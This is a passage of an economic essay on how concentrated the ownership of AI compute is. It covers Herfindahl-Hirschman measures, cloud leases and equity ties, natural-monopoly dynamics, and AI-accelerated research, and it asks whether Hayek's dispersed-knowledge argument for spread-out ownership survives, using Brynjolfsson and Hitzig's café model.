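A lab that rents chips decides how to use them from day to day, such as whether to train a new model or answer customers. The cloud company decides anything the contract doesn't settle, and whether to renew. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, so he is both a direct competitor of Anthropic and one of its landlords.

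Weights can also be outside their owner's control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, running copies of the weights on its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may lack operational control over this kind of compute and be unable to switch it to research. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these sales until 2026, and has received none since a renegotiation in April of that year.

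The labs have begun to buy their own chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPU chips from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them, and Epoch expects Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), the financial writer Matthew Klein writes that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". If he is right, about two more very large companies will join the owners of compute.

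### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, summarizes the ownership column in a single number. Google's 25% adds 625 points, Microsoft adds 306, Amazon 156, Meta 127 and Oracle 25. CoreWeave and xAI together add 26, for a total of about 1,265. Epoch does not name the remaining owners, but it thinks CoreWeave is the sixth largest, so no other company should have much more than 4%. Even if all the others were as big as CoreWeave and all Chinese companies counted as a single owner, the index would reach only about 1,360.

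Eight owners of equal size would score 1,250 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the agencies kept after the change of administration in 2025, treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. AI compute is therefore well below that threshold, but a merger of Google and Microsoft would add 875 points and put it above.

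The guidelines use shares of sales in a market, while Epoch's figures are shares of chips owned, including Meta's, which Meta doesn't rent out. But indices based on sales and usage are similar. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, puts the index for the cloud market at 1,410, with three hyperscalers holding 63% of the market. On OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, the index for model usage is about 1,150 and the largest provider has a 19% share.

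The count of business ties is less reassuring. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that among 740 compute and hardware firms, a tenth account for about 86% of known ties. The network's HHI is only 540 on the usual scale, because it includes hundreds of small firms and even the firm with the most ties has a modest share.

On these measures the second premise, that there are many owners, holds for compute if "many" can mean about eight. Hayek was thinking of the thousands of employers in a national economy. Far more companies sell chatbots and other services built on top of that compute, but many of them run their products on the same few companies' chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several apparently different models may depend on one cloud provider or one chip supplier. Such shared dependence could undermine the third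 premise, that the owners act independently, and the HHI doesn't measure it. The town whose landlords all owed money to one banker had the same score of 1,000 as the town whose landlords were independent.

### One manufacturer behind most of the chips

The same stock of chips looks much more concentrated when measured by designer. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or at least 65%. Google's TPUs made up nearly 20%. Those two shares alone give an HHI above 4,500, more than twice the guideline threshold.

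Google depends on Nvidia least, since TPUs supply most of its compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are developing their own designs. But these companies still need a factory to make their chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Microsoft's newest AI chip, the Maia 200, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. It also makes the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei is the main exception, and it sells almost entirely to Chinese customers, whose purchases of all brands come to about 5% of the world total. TSMC must therefore have made around 95% of the stock, which gives an index of about 9,000. TSMC's most advanced production lines in turn need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

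Nvidia and TSMC are only partly like the banker, who could call in his loans at any time. Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold, and a supplier has power only over future deliveries. That power matters a great deal when the stock of chips is more than doubling every year, because a cloud company that Nvidia put at the back of the queue would soon have a much smaller share of the total. Nvidia and TSMC have also had good commercial reasons to keep selling to everyone.

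Nvidia has an interest in spreading ownership of its chips. If Google, Microsoft and a few others bought them all, they could bargain down the price or replace Nvidia with their own designs. So Nvidia supports smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, sometimes by investing in them. Epoch attributes this support to Nvidia's wish to keep a few large buyers from dominating the market. Classical liberals would recognise this mechanism, in which a seller creates more owners by pursuing its own profits. But a neocloud that gets both its chips and part of its capital from Nvidia is much less independent than it appears in a list of owners.

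### Cloud companies as landlords and shareholders

The leading cloud companies also own shares in the labs that rent from them. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The investors had received large equity stakes and rights to part of the revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. The partners also shared sensitive technical and business information. The staff thought these terms could make it harder for a lab to switch clouds and for other developers to get compute.

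These last points were predictions. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, supported publishing the facts but dissented from the section on possible harms. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

Since then the labs have become less tied to a single partner, and the partners have invested in more than one lab. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI has since signed with Amazon as well. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft and Nvidia now each have a financial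 interest in both leading independent labs.

Economists disagree about how much shared ownership of this kind weakens competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher where the same investment funds held shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. Neither result applies directly to AI, because the funds only held shares in the airlines, whereas Microsoft and Google also supply the labs with computing power, resell their models and compete with them.

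Leases probably give a cloud company more leverage over a lab than shares do, though the evidence is mixed. Epoch estimates that around 39% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 was at one Amazon campus in Indiana. The campus runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic would have to rework software tuned for them to run it on another make of chip. It could not have replaced that capacity in a week, especially in a year when rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30%. But Amazon also depended on Anthropic. Epoch roughly estimates that Anthropic was using more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity, and Amazon would have struggled to find another customer of that size. Anthropic also rents from Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which limits its dependence on any one supplier, and it is buying TPUs so that it can rent less.

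Some labs have governance structures meant to keep investors from taking control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat, according to court papers that the New York Times reported on in March 2025. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. After the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation had more formal control than Microsoft, although it held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%.

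OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back in his job, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

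## Whether competition keeps ownership spread

At the end of 2025, about eight companies owned most AI compute, and even fewer developed the leading models. Hayek relied largely on competition to keep ownership spread among many people. Competition usually keeps many bakers in business, but in some industries it tends to leave a single seller, and AI shares some features with those industries.

### How one seller can undercut the rest

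Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets. Training an AI model is like laying the pipes, in that it costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion.

Some invented figures show how this favours the largest seller. Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and that the chip time to produce a million tokens costs $2. Counting a million tokens as one unit, a company's average cost depends on how many units it sells over the model's life:

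| Units sold | Training cost per unit | Chip cost per unit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 1 billion | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 billion | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 5 billion | $0.40 | $2.00 | $2.40 |

If company A sells four billion units and company B sells one billion, A can charge $3 and make 50 cents on each unit, while B loses a dollar on each at that price. If B raises its price, it loses customers and its average cost rises further. Eventually B gives up and A supplies all five billion units. The monopoly spends $12 billion, $2 billion less than the two companies spent together, but it doesn't have to pass the saving on to customers.

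In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, training an AI model is worthwhile only if the supplier's margin on each unit, multiplied by the units it expects to sell, covers the training cost. If training costs $2 billion and each unit costs $2 to supply, a company charging $3 must sell two billion units to recover the $2 billion, so a market of five billion units has room for two companies. At $2.50 a company must sell four billion, so there is room for only one. A price war helps customers while it lasts, but it raises the sales each company needs to survive.

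In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra apply this reasoning to AI and add economies of scope to economies of scale. One model can correct prose, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. They argue that as training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. In the invented example, doubling the training cost to $4 billion leaves room for only one company at $3 a unit, but if customers also buy twice as much, there is room for two again. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the cost of a leading model or the expected profit from it would rise faster.

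The cost of training frontier models is rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes slower growth, but the cost still roughly doubles each year because training compute grows 2.5-fold while hardware gets only 25% cheaper.

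An AI company can sell to the whole world from a few data centres, whereas a water company can serve only the city its pipes reach. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks this makes concentration more dangerous in AI than in earlier industries. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments, anxious to keep up with foreign rivals, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use that advantage to buy up energy, logistics and much else. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe, and says it depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the leading models.

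### Chips, ageing models and customers who switch

In the example, the chip cost stayed at $2 however much a company sold. A constant cost is roughly right for water, since a pipe with spare room can serve one more house at almost no cost. But an AI company that gains users faster than it planned has to find more chips at short notice.

Anthropic had this problem in 2026. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing for a stock market listing, which blamed $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts.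 Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, about the same percentage as in the second quarter. This is not a clean test of economies of scale, because its research spending and prices were changing too.

Suppose company A in the example has to pay $4 a unit for the chips to serve its fourth billion. Its average cost rises from $2.50 to $3.00, and each further customer costs it $4. Company B can serve the same customer for $2 if it has spare chips. Being the largest seller is an advantage only if the company ordered enough chips in advance.

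Models also become outdated much faster than pipes wear out. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, all four top labs had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. Each new generation gives customers a reason to consider switching, so today's largest seller can lose its position within a year. But every company also has to pay for training again, and those that can't pay drop out. Rapid ageing therefore makes the leader's position less secure, but it doesn't obviously make room for more companies.

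Finally, a business can use several models at once, sending easy questions to a cheap one and hard questions to an expensive one, whereas a house has one water supply. Switching models often takes only a few changed lines of code, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter make it easier. Marciniak points out that switching is harder for a company that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider. Korinek and Vipra expect ordinary users to be slow to switch as well, since someone who already pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot is reluctant to pay for a second.

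### Data, talent and contracts

A barrier to entry is anything that makes it harder for a new company to compete than for an existing one. Data feedback is a well-known barrier for search engines: more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this matters less for language models, because user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if extra data loses its usefulness fast enough, learning from users can favour the company that is behind, because it gains more from its next million conversations than the leader does.

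Training data is probably a bigger obstacle. Google and Meta train models on data from their own platforms, and xAI uses posts from X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. Meanwhile, less of the web is open to outsiders. Korinek and Vipra cite Richard Fletcher's finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. OpenAI trained its early models before these restrictions spread, so newcomers today face a disadvantage that OpenAI did not.

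Talent is a barrier to entry because researchers want to work where the chips are. It also takes years to train people who can build a frontier model, so a new company has to hire them from the leaders at a premium. But employees can leave and take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for first place.

Talent can also move back to the largest companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that was training its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. None of these deals was formally a takeover. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs were an important reason for all three.

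Long-term contracts for compute are the newest barrier and probably the largest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from an amended version of the filing that, by 10 November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest by 2045. The largest commitment that Rijo mentions is about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud.

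The total is not entirely firm. A week earlier it was $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion came with conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That figure left out another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments* (2026).

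These contracts protect Anthropic by giving it cheaper compute than a newcomer who rents by the month can get, and by reserving data centres that then cannot serve anyone else. A start-up could hardly get the same terms, because no cloud company would believe its promise to pay until 2045. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a firm can also deter rivals by paying for capacity in advance, since it will then want to use all of it, even at a low price. Some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If so, in a price war it would lose less by selling answers cheaply than by leaving chips idle.

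The same contracts could ruin Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained in December 2025 that the company must order capacity years before it knows its revenue. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. If Anthropic failed, the cloud companies would still own their chips and could rent them to someone else, so there would be fewer labs but the ownership of compute would hardly change.

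These contracts also give cloud companies the confidence to build. Some of the capacity Anthropic has reserved would not exist without its promise to pay, so its contracts don't simply take chips away from others.

### What the growth of the two largest labs implies

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two and 84% after five. If they split the 84% equally, they alone would add about 3,550 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of compute use, almost twice the level at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated.

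This example only extrapolates growth rates, and Epoch itself calls it naïve. The two labs' share would reach 112% after a sixth year, so the rates would have to change before then. The result is also very sensitive to those rates. If the labs grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share after five years would be 32%. Epoch based the fourfold rate on OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 and the world's rate on its growth in 2025, and warned that this was too little evidence for a stable trend.

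Labs would also need the money to keep growing this fast. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. Once the labs had used up the compute that now goes to other customers, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending more than doubled every year, which Epoch thinks would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

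The example still shows that if the labs' growth stays near fourfold, their share of compute could double in two and a half years, which is less time than many antitrust cases take. But even 84% would be a share of the compute used, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others could still own the chips.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra identify another force, which has no counterpart in water or search. AI models already do much of the programming, so a lab with a better model can build the next one faster. If that advantage compounds, the leading lab could keep pulling further ahead.

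There is now fairly strong evidence of such a speed-up at one company. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

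Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November the company warned investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and on 10 November it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the first version of the filing that automating AI research is the company's core business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

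Whether the speed-up concentrates the industry depends on how soon rivals get it too. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, and AI doubles A's pace. If B never gets the same help, then after a year A has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and B has made one, so A's lead has grown from three months' worth to fifteen. But B's models may speed up its research just as much once they reach the level A's had three months earlier. B would then stay three months behind indefinitely, though its models would be further behind than before, because A would now make six months' worth of progress in three months.

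A lab's advantage can spread to rivals when its researchers change jobs or when rivals study its released models. But a lab can keep its best models for internal use, and Korinek and Vipra note that the leading labs publish much less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the evidence could help other developers speed up. If Anthropic is right, only secrecy keeps rivals from using that knowledge.

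METR's estimate covers Anthropic alone. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much, the feedback has kept the leaders in the same order but made it harder for anyone else to join them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have pulled away. Mowshowitz thinks it lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

### Entrants, prices and changes of leader

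Predictions of monopoly have a poor record so far. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra's first draft described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024 they had to rewrite it, because 16 labs had produced models that beat the original GPT-4. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked third on a popular leaderboard where users compare answers. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Moonshot's K3 is a more recent example.

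Leaders have changed too. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. By autumn, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had the momentum. Anthropic was still ahead in revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to Lü's *Anthropic营收增速下滑* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

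These changes of leader mostly involve the same companies. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were the top four labs on the leaderboard in November 2024, and they and Meta were the five labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. Customers benefit when Google overtakes OpenAI, since each has to keep improving, but this does not increase the number of owners. Even xAI, which entered rapidly, needed the backing of one of the world's richest men, and in 2026 it rented out its first large data centre to Anthropic.

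Falling prices are better evidence that competition is working. Korinek and Vipra found that the cost of a given amount of output from OpenAI's models fell by 92% in under 20 months. Zhao's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, quotes an index that put the price of Anthropic's tokens at a record low in October 2026. Zhao adds that open-weight models had pushed prices down, so business customers were using much more AI without spending more, and that Meta, Google and Chinese developers were selling near-frontier models at deep discounts.

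Low prices are harder to interpret in an industry with high fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra compare the AI industry to the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money for years hoping to be among the few survivors, which then raised their profits. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts that the newsletter capefearadvisors discusses in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Customers paid much less than the company's full costs, and investors covered the difference. Prices will have to rise, or costs per answer fall a long way, before all the present labs can break even.

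*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a gentler outcome, in which AI ends up like the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost, and most of the value going to users. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because power stations can compete but the grid that connects them is a textbook natural monopoly, which governments regulate or own. The paper also cites the railways, which went through a long period of consolidation.

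The market may also split. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenario, a few closed labs sell expensive models to the minority of customers who need the best, while cheap open models handle routine work for everyone else. There would then be many competitors across all tokens sold, but only two or three for the most demanding work. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers, so a high concentration index doesn't prove that anyone has market power. The number of owners still matters for Hayek's argument, as it did with the landlord who bought all his houses fairly.

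Amodei thinks that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much compute. He thinks open models would help only partly, since they need compute as well. He made these points in a long post on X, summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on a podcast in August 2026 that he had heard Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, and Amodei said that believing AI tends to concentrate power was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

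The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued instead that the rules Anthropic favours would make developers queue for approval and leave only companies like Anthropic able to comply. Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies. Both men have interests at stake, and both could be right, because a costly approval process would add to the fixed cost of training.

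Amodei distinguishes concentrated power from a small number of companies. That distinction allows for an economy in which millions of firms all rent their AI from four or five companies.

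## Whether dispersed knowledge still favours dispersed ownership

The firms that rent AI will stay numerous only if small owners keep an advantage over large ones. Hayek thought they had one because they know things about their own work that nobody at a distant head office can know. AI may weaken this advantage, since it can record and process far more of that knowledge than people at a head office could before.

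### What the person on the spot knows

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planning board with enough information could run a socialist economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could have that information. He granted that a committee of experts might master scientific knowledge, the knowledge of general rules. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may earn his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and they lose much of their value when officials turn them into statistics, because statistics leave out differences of place and quality that may matter for a particular decision.

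The person on the spot also has to fit her plans to the rest of the economy, and can do so by watching prices. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why.

Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge is about who should decide, and only indirectly about who should own. He wrote that society can use what an individual knows only if the decisions are "left to him or are made with his active coöperation". A large company could take the second option by consulting its branch managers. Hayek disliked monopoly, which he called a halfway house between central planning and competition. But his argument supports dispersed ownership only if there is also a reason for the person with the knowledge to own the asset.

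### A café chain and its headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give that reason in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, then consider whether it still holds if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford. Zoë Hitzig, a fellow at Harvard, was also working at OpenAI when they presented the work in September 2025. Their model builds on Grossman and Hart's idea that an asset's owner decides whatever contracts leave open.

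One of their examples is a café chain with two local managers and a headquarters. The three first agree on who will own the two cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as the hours a manager spends learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce something together and bargain over the surplus. The two managers cannot make a deal without headquarters.

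The three bargain according to the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what they would add if the three joined in random order. Half the time, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone. One time in six, she joins second, after headquarters, and adds what she and headquarters can earn together. One time in three, she joins last and adds what all three can earn beyond what the other two can. So she receives half of what her effort adds to her solo earnings, a sixth of what it adds to her earnings with headquarters, and a third of what it adds when all three cooperate.

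The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, because all three together control everything. Ownership affects the other parts because a manager who owns her café can keep running it if the talks fail, while one who doesn't has nothing to fall back on. Everyone keeps only part of what their effort adds, so everyone does too little. An ownership arrangement that gets more effort out of all of them therefore produces more surplus.

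Two numbers determine how much effort the managers make. Lambda (λ), which is at least 1, measures the gain from coordination. Effort is λ times as valuable when the cafés are under common direction as when each stands alone. Alpha (α), which lies between 0 and 1, is what a manager's effort can achieve alone as a fraction of what the same effort adds when she works with headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of effort adds $60 to what a manager and headquarters can earn from her café, and that α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of the $60, which is $10, plus half of the $12 that the hour adds to her solo earnings, which is $6. That makes $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has no solo earnings, but coordination multiplies the $60 by λ. She then gets $15 if λ is 1.5 and $18 if λ is 1.8. In symbols, central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than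 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold central ownership makes everyone try harder and is more efficient.

This calculation leaves out Hayek's point. To include it, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her knowledge of the neighbourhood, without which her café produces nothing. If she cannot transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café when it bargains with her alone, because it lacks the other manager's knowledge. Coordination therefore doesn't affect the comparison. She gets $10 for her hour if headquarters owns the café and $16 if she does, while headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is therefore more efficient when knowledge cannot be transferred, however large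 λ is.

AI could make the knowledge transferable. Cameras, sales records and transcripts capture much of what happens in a shop, and a model trained on the work of experienced staff can learn habits they never put into words. Headquarters could then own both the café and the knowledge, and central ownership would again be more efficient if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

### When headquarters cannot process everything

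Even a headquarters that receives every fact may be unable to use them all. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them. Only those K gain from coordination, but all N managers lose their fallback. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

The fraction N/K grows as headquarters can process a smaller share of the cafés, and the bracketed term grows as managers become better at managing alone. With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α. The table gives the value that λ must exceed for a chain of ten cafés.

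| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | Threshold if α = 0.2 | Threshold if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

With α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process five of the ten cafés passes the test only if coordination makes effort about two and a half times as valuable. If it can process all ten, coordination needs to raise the value of effort by only about a quarter. If coordination raised that value by half, headquarters would pass once it could process nine cafés. AI raises K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in very large stores of data.

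The formula compares two extremes, in which headquarters owns every café or none. A chain that can process the knowledge of five cafés could buy those five and leave the others to their managers. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in the slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe a similar gradual shift, in which more knowledge moves to the centre as K rises.

The thresholds are also sufficient but not necessary, so falling short of them doesn't show that local ownership is better. With two cafés, α at 0.2 and λ at 1.5, the managers try a little less under central ownership, but headquarters tries harder, which may more than make up for the managers' lost effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real industry, so their model gives the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

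### Cookies, satellites and supermarkets

The best historical evidence for the model comes from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, its co-founder, said that "the manager’s responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. Head-office managers, rather than store managers, decided what each store would stock.

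Over the same decades, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, according to figures cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The four largest companies' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of the rise in national concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. A town might therefore have as many shops as before, but fewer locally owned ones.

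Information technology was probably one of several causes. Studies they cite found that firms that spent heavily on it grew larger, more in sales than in staff, and that large investments in software predicted later gains in market share. Chains also buy in bulk, which would have helped them even without satellites.

Almost all of this happened before current AI. It supports the idea that better information technology moves decisions to the centre, but it cannot show how much further AI will move them. The chapter's most direct AI example is Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment in having one of its models run a small shop, which made no profit.

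Several forces could still keep decisions local. AI may learn little about rare cases with hardly any data. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own, and trading programs gain from running close to the exchange. Contracts between machines will leave gaps, so an AI agent on the spot may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. Laws may require a licensed pilot or doctor, block mergers or forbid companies from pooling personal data, and people may prefer a human judge.

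Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to matter for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. This follows fairly directly from their premise that AI will match people at all cognitive work. They are less sure about the transition, when fast reactions to local events may be especially valuable. In the working paper's abstract, they write that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, but in the abstract for the published volume they write that it "can shift" it.

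### Knowledge that does not exist yet

A central planner cannot collect knowledge that does not yet exist. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay responding to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no analysis of earlier data could have found the demand. On this view, competition creates much of the knowledge a planner would need, and that knowledge would no longer be produced if the planner abolished competition.

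This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy, because a single planner has no rivals to prove him wrong. It is a weaker argument for small ownership. Morita overrode his colleagues from the top of a large company, and a chain with a thousand shops can try out a new product in ten of them. A few big firms that compete with each other could go on making discoveries like the Walkman.

The argument from prices has a similar reach. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, holds that a company can plan its own production only because outside markets put prices on what it buys and sells. A company that absorbed all its suppliers and customers would have no market prices to plan with. He expects that AI may make companies plan more, but not necessarily better. His argument sets a very high limit on company size, however, since fifty giant firms trading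 with one another would still have market prices. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, also defends Hayek's essay, but accepts that AI substantially strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, including coordination within hierarchies.

Defenders of Hayek can therefore accept nearly all of the café model and still reject central planning. But the fourth premise holds only if something keeps owners numerous. Once local knowledge can be transferred, the knowledge argument mostly supports competition between firms, however few and large they are.

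### More efficient and less free

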